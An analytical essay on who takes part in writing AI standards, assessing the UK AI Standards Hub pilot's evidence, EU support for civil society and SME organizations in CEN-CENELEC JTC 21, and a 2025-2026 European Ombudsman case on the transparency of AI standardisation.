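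A score of six is only mildly positive, and the 68% would have fallen to 56% if three people had answered differently. In the most favourable result, 82.4% thought the Hub was a good place to collaborate and share knowledge. Taylor and colleagues don't state how many people answered that question. It can't have been all 29, because no whole number out of 29 gives 82.4%, but the figure would fit 14 out of 17.

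The wording of the statement about standards development also matters, because it combined influence with engagement and referred to the "UK AI community" rather than the respondent. Someone who had enjoyed two webinars could agree with it without knowing anyone who had joined a committee.

### Clicks, comments and seats

The 793 clicks from the Hub's database to draft standards on BSI's website are closer to actual participation, but a click only opens a page, and one person can click many times. Taylor and colleagues don't report how many comments BSI received or what ART/1 did with them. BSI also used some of the Hub's events to encourage newcomers to comment to ART/1, but the evaluation doesn't report whether any did.

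The regulators' forum has a clearer record. It grew from 21 people to 71, drawn from 25 regulatory bodies. Regulators had told the Hub that they understood standards too little and had no time to influence them. A forum can help them understand standards, and its growth shows that they found it worth attending, but not that any of them then found time to serve on a standards committee.

To find out whether participation has widened, an evaluator would need to know how many people joined a committee after using the Hub, whom they represented, how long they stayed and whether the committee accepted any of their proposals. The partners also wanted a measure of this kind, and suggested the percentage increase in UK participation. Taylor and colleagues recommended setting targets, with the pilot's results as a baseline. A baseline made of accounts and clicks would mostly help a later evaluator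 track use of the Hub rather than participation in committees.

It would be unfair to blame the pilot for the missing evidence, because standards take years to write and DSIT sent out its survey four months after the launch. Some interviewees also described a benefit that can't be measured by counting seats. One, from civil society, complained that standards bodies give newcomers no introduction, only "very boring documents", and thought that training like the Hub's let people do more than "just turning up and casting a vote". This suggests that training may make participants more effective once they have a seat.

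The partners listed civil society's limited involvement among the pilot's problems and proposed more training to address it. For another problem, the concentration of interest around London, they proposed events in other cities and money for travel. The contrast is odd, because a charity in London may also be unable to spare anyone to take part. The partners did suggest a fellowship programme for people who take part in standards development, but as a possible addition to the training.

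### Who sits on the committees?

SC 42's membership totals don't show how many of its experts come from charities or small firms. Across all the subjects ISO works on, consumer interests account for less than 1% of the stakeholders recorded in its technical bodies, according to a 2024 internal assessment cited by ECOS, which led an EU expert group on civil society and SMEs in international standards work. The share in SC 42 could be higher or lower.

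The group could not compile figures on the balance of interests in national committees. It found that 57% of the European national bodies in a related review had permanent places for SMEs and civil society in their governing or advisory structures, while 27% had no such arrangement. Those structures oversee the national body and don't draft standards. For Britain, the useful comparison would be between ART/1's membership by type of organization before October 2022 and its membership now.

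JTC 21, the European committee, has tried to count who takes part. Its Inclusiveness task group, which works on widening participation, sent out a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

This is surprising, because Galvagna had reported two years earlier that most of the experts were company employees. But the two accounts don't reliably show a trend, because the Commission gives neither the number of experts who replied nor the size of each group, and "independents" may include consultants whose clients are technology companies. The full results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission also can't check the results against the membership list, because the list includes the national body that appointed each expert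 but not the expert's employer.

Even an accurate count of participants would not measure how much time each one spends. A company can assign someone to standards work full time, while an academic may join one call a month.

### What Europe has tried

Most of the experts Galvagna consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of JTC 21 described prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time required, an opaque and complicated process, and the dominance of industry. The sample was small, partly because secrecy over JTC 21's membership made it hard to find people to interview. In a workshop for civil society groups, few participants felt confident enough to contribute much.

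Training like the Hub's should help with the complexity and the lack of confidence, but it wouldn't give newcomers the time to take part or more influence against a well-staffed company. Galvagna proposed that the EU entitle more kinds of organizations to funding and a place in the process, award more StandICT fellowships to people from civil society, and create or fund a central hub to help subject experts contribute. The last proposal resembles the British Hub, but Galvagna proposed it together with funding and guaranteed access.

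EU law on standards already gives special status to four kinds of representative organization. The current ones are ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. They can join any CEN or CENELEC committee without applying. They sit as observers on the main committees and as experts with equal rights in the working groups, which draft the standards. They have no vote, but can register a formal opinion on a draft when the national bodies vote.

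The EU also gives them annual grants, which the European Commission says average €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for SBS. The grants cover work on standards of every kind, including those for toys and machinery.

The results in JTC 21 are uneven. SBS leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the AI Act. ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC takes part in several and has chaired the Inclusiveness task group since it began in January 2023. ECOS seems mainly to follow the work from a distance, although it has the same right to a seat as the others and more than twice ETUC's grant. An environmental organization may reasonably have other priorities, and a guaranteed seat is useful only to a group that wants to spend its limited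 staff time on AI.

The European record is better evidence of participation than the Hub's survey because it identifies organizations with particular roles in the drafting. Their influence is harder to establish. The leader of a working group can affect its agenda and will know the drafts well, but the leader's job is to help the experts agree. The Commission doesn't identify any requirement that one of the four organizations added to a draft or changed.

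International work shows more clearly how an organization can attend meetings and still have little influence. CEN and CENELEC often adopt ISO and IEC documents, and in June 2023 about 34% of CEN's standards had come from ISO and 74% of CENELEC's from IEC. The four organizations can join the European committee that handles such a document, but by then the international experts have usually reached a consensus. According to ECOS, the organizations can submit comments during the European enquiry but cannot attend the ISO or IEC meetings where experts decide how to respond, so they cannot defend their proposals there.

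Organizations can apply for liaison status to take part in the international committee itself, but the rules set no deadline for handling applications, so an organization can miss an important round of comments while it waits. The AI Act has partly avoided this problem, because the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute for the quality management standard it needed. The European standard came from the working group that SBS leads.

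The expert group's proposals include national funding for civil society and small firms, and more active support from national bodies when these organizations apply for liaison status. The group did not propose guaranteed seats in ISO or IEC. The group, which included CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, held that non-profit organizations can take part "only with specific funding".

According to the European Commission, EU grants now cover most of the four organizations' costs, but the organizations still struggle with the length and expense of international projects, how standards bodies govern themselves, and a lack of awareness and skills. Training therefore remains useful after an organization has funding and a seat.

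### Are the committees already open?

In a letter attached to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, CEN and CENELEC argued that their process is transparent. Their rules are public, and every European standard goes through an enquiry in which any interested party can comment through a national body. They said they had gone beyond their usual practice for AI, with a JTC 21 website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers. The Commission added that companies are the main users of these standards and have technical knowledge the work requires.

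Much of this is fair. A standard that developers can't apply would protect nobody, and ISO's and CEN's procedures do offer outsiders a way in. But openness doesn't guarantee balance. A committee could admit everyone who applied and still consist mostly of people whose employers could afford to send them. Under World Trade Organization principles, an international standards body should be open to relevant bodies from all member countries. EU law also calls for appropriate representation and effective participation by SMEs and civil society.

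The process is also least open while experts are drafting. CEN and CENELEC start the public enquiry when a draft is ready, and their rules restrict working documents to the bodies cooperating in the work. Under a code of conduct, participants must not reveal who else was involved unless they have consent or the information is in official minutes. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

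Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and do more to balance the interests represented. It argued that harmonized standards are part of EU law, so the people writing them should meet the law's requirements for openness.

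The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN's and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Companies that provide AI systems could not make that declaration, so the committee would lose their expertise.

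This is a good reason not to ban people with a commercial interest, but a weak reason to keep their employers' names secret. A rule could require experts to disclose their employers and still let them take part. Such a rule would also threaten CEN and CENELEC's income less than free access to drafts might, because they sell standards and not membership lists.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its efforts on inclusiveness, but said that important issues remained over public access to minutes and the committee's composition. She noted that the Court of Justice had ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished harmonized standards, but had not decided whether the same applies to records of how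 experts wrote them.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the case, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made a series of suggestions.

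The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, since CEN and CENELEC are private organizations. It doesn't establish whether large companies dominate JTC 21. Publishing affiliations would make this much easier to check and would cost far less than a new grant scheme.

### Questions that more seats would leave open

Galvagna doubted that wider participation would be enough, even if it were achieved. For example, the proposed AI Act required a biometric identification system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". If a face recognition system wrongly flagged one passer-by in a thousand, a station with 50,000 passengers a day would have 50 false alarms daily. An engineer can measure the error rate, and a rights group can explain what happens to people the police stop by mistake, but neither has a mandate to decide how many false alarms the public should accept.

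Galvagna expected neither the law nor the standards to answer such questions, and suggested that the Commission write its own detailed rules, called "common specifications", where standards fell short. Another suggestion was a benchmarking institute that could work on the issues JTC 21 avoided. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

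The European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope, structure and the level of detail in their requirements. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after the Official Journal has cited it. But the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the law's requirements. If the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy, very different error rates might meet that requirement, and the committee would in effect choose among them.
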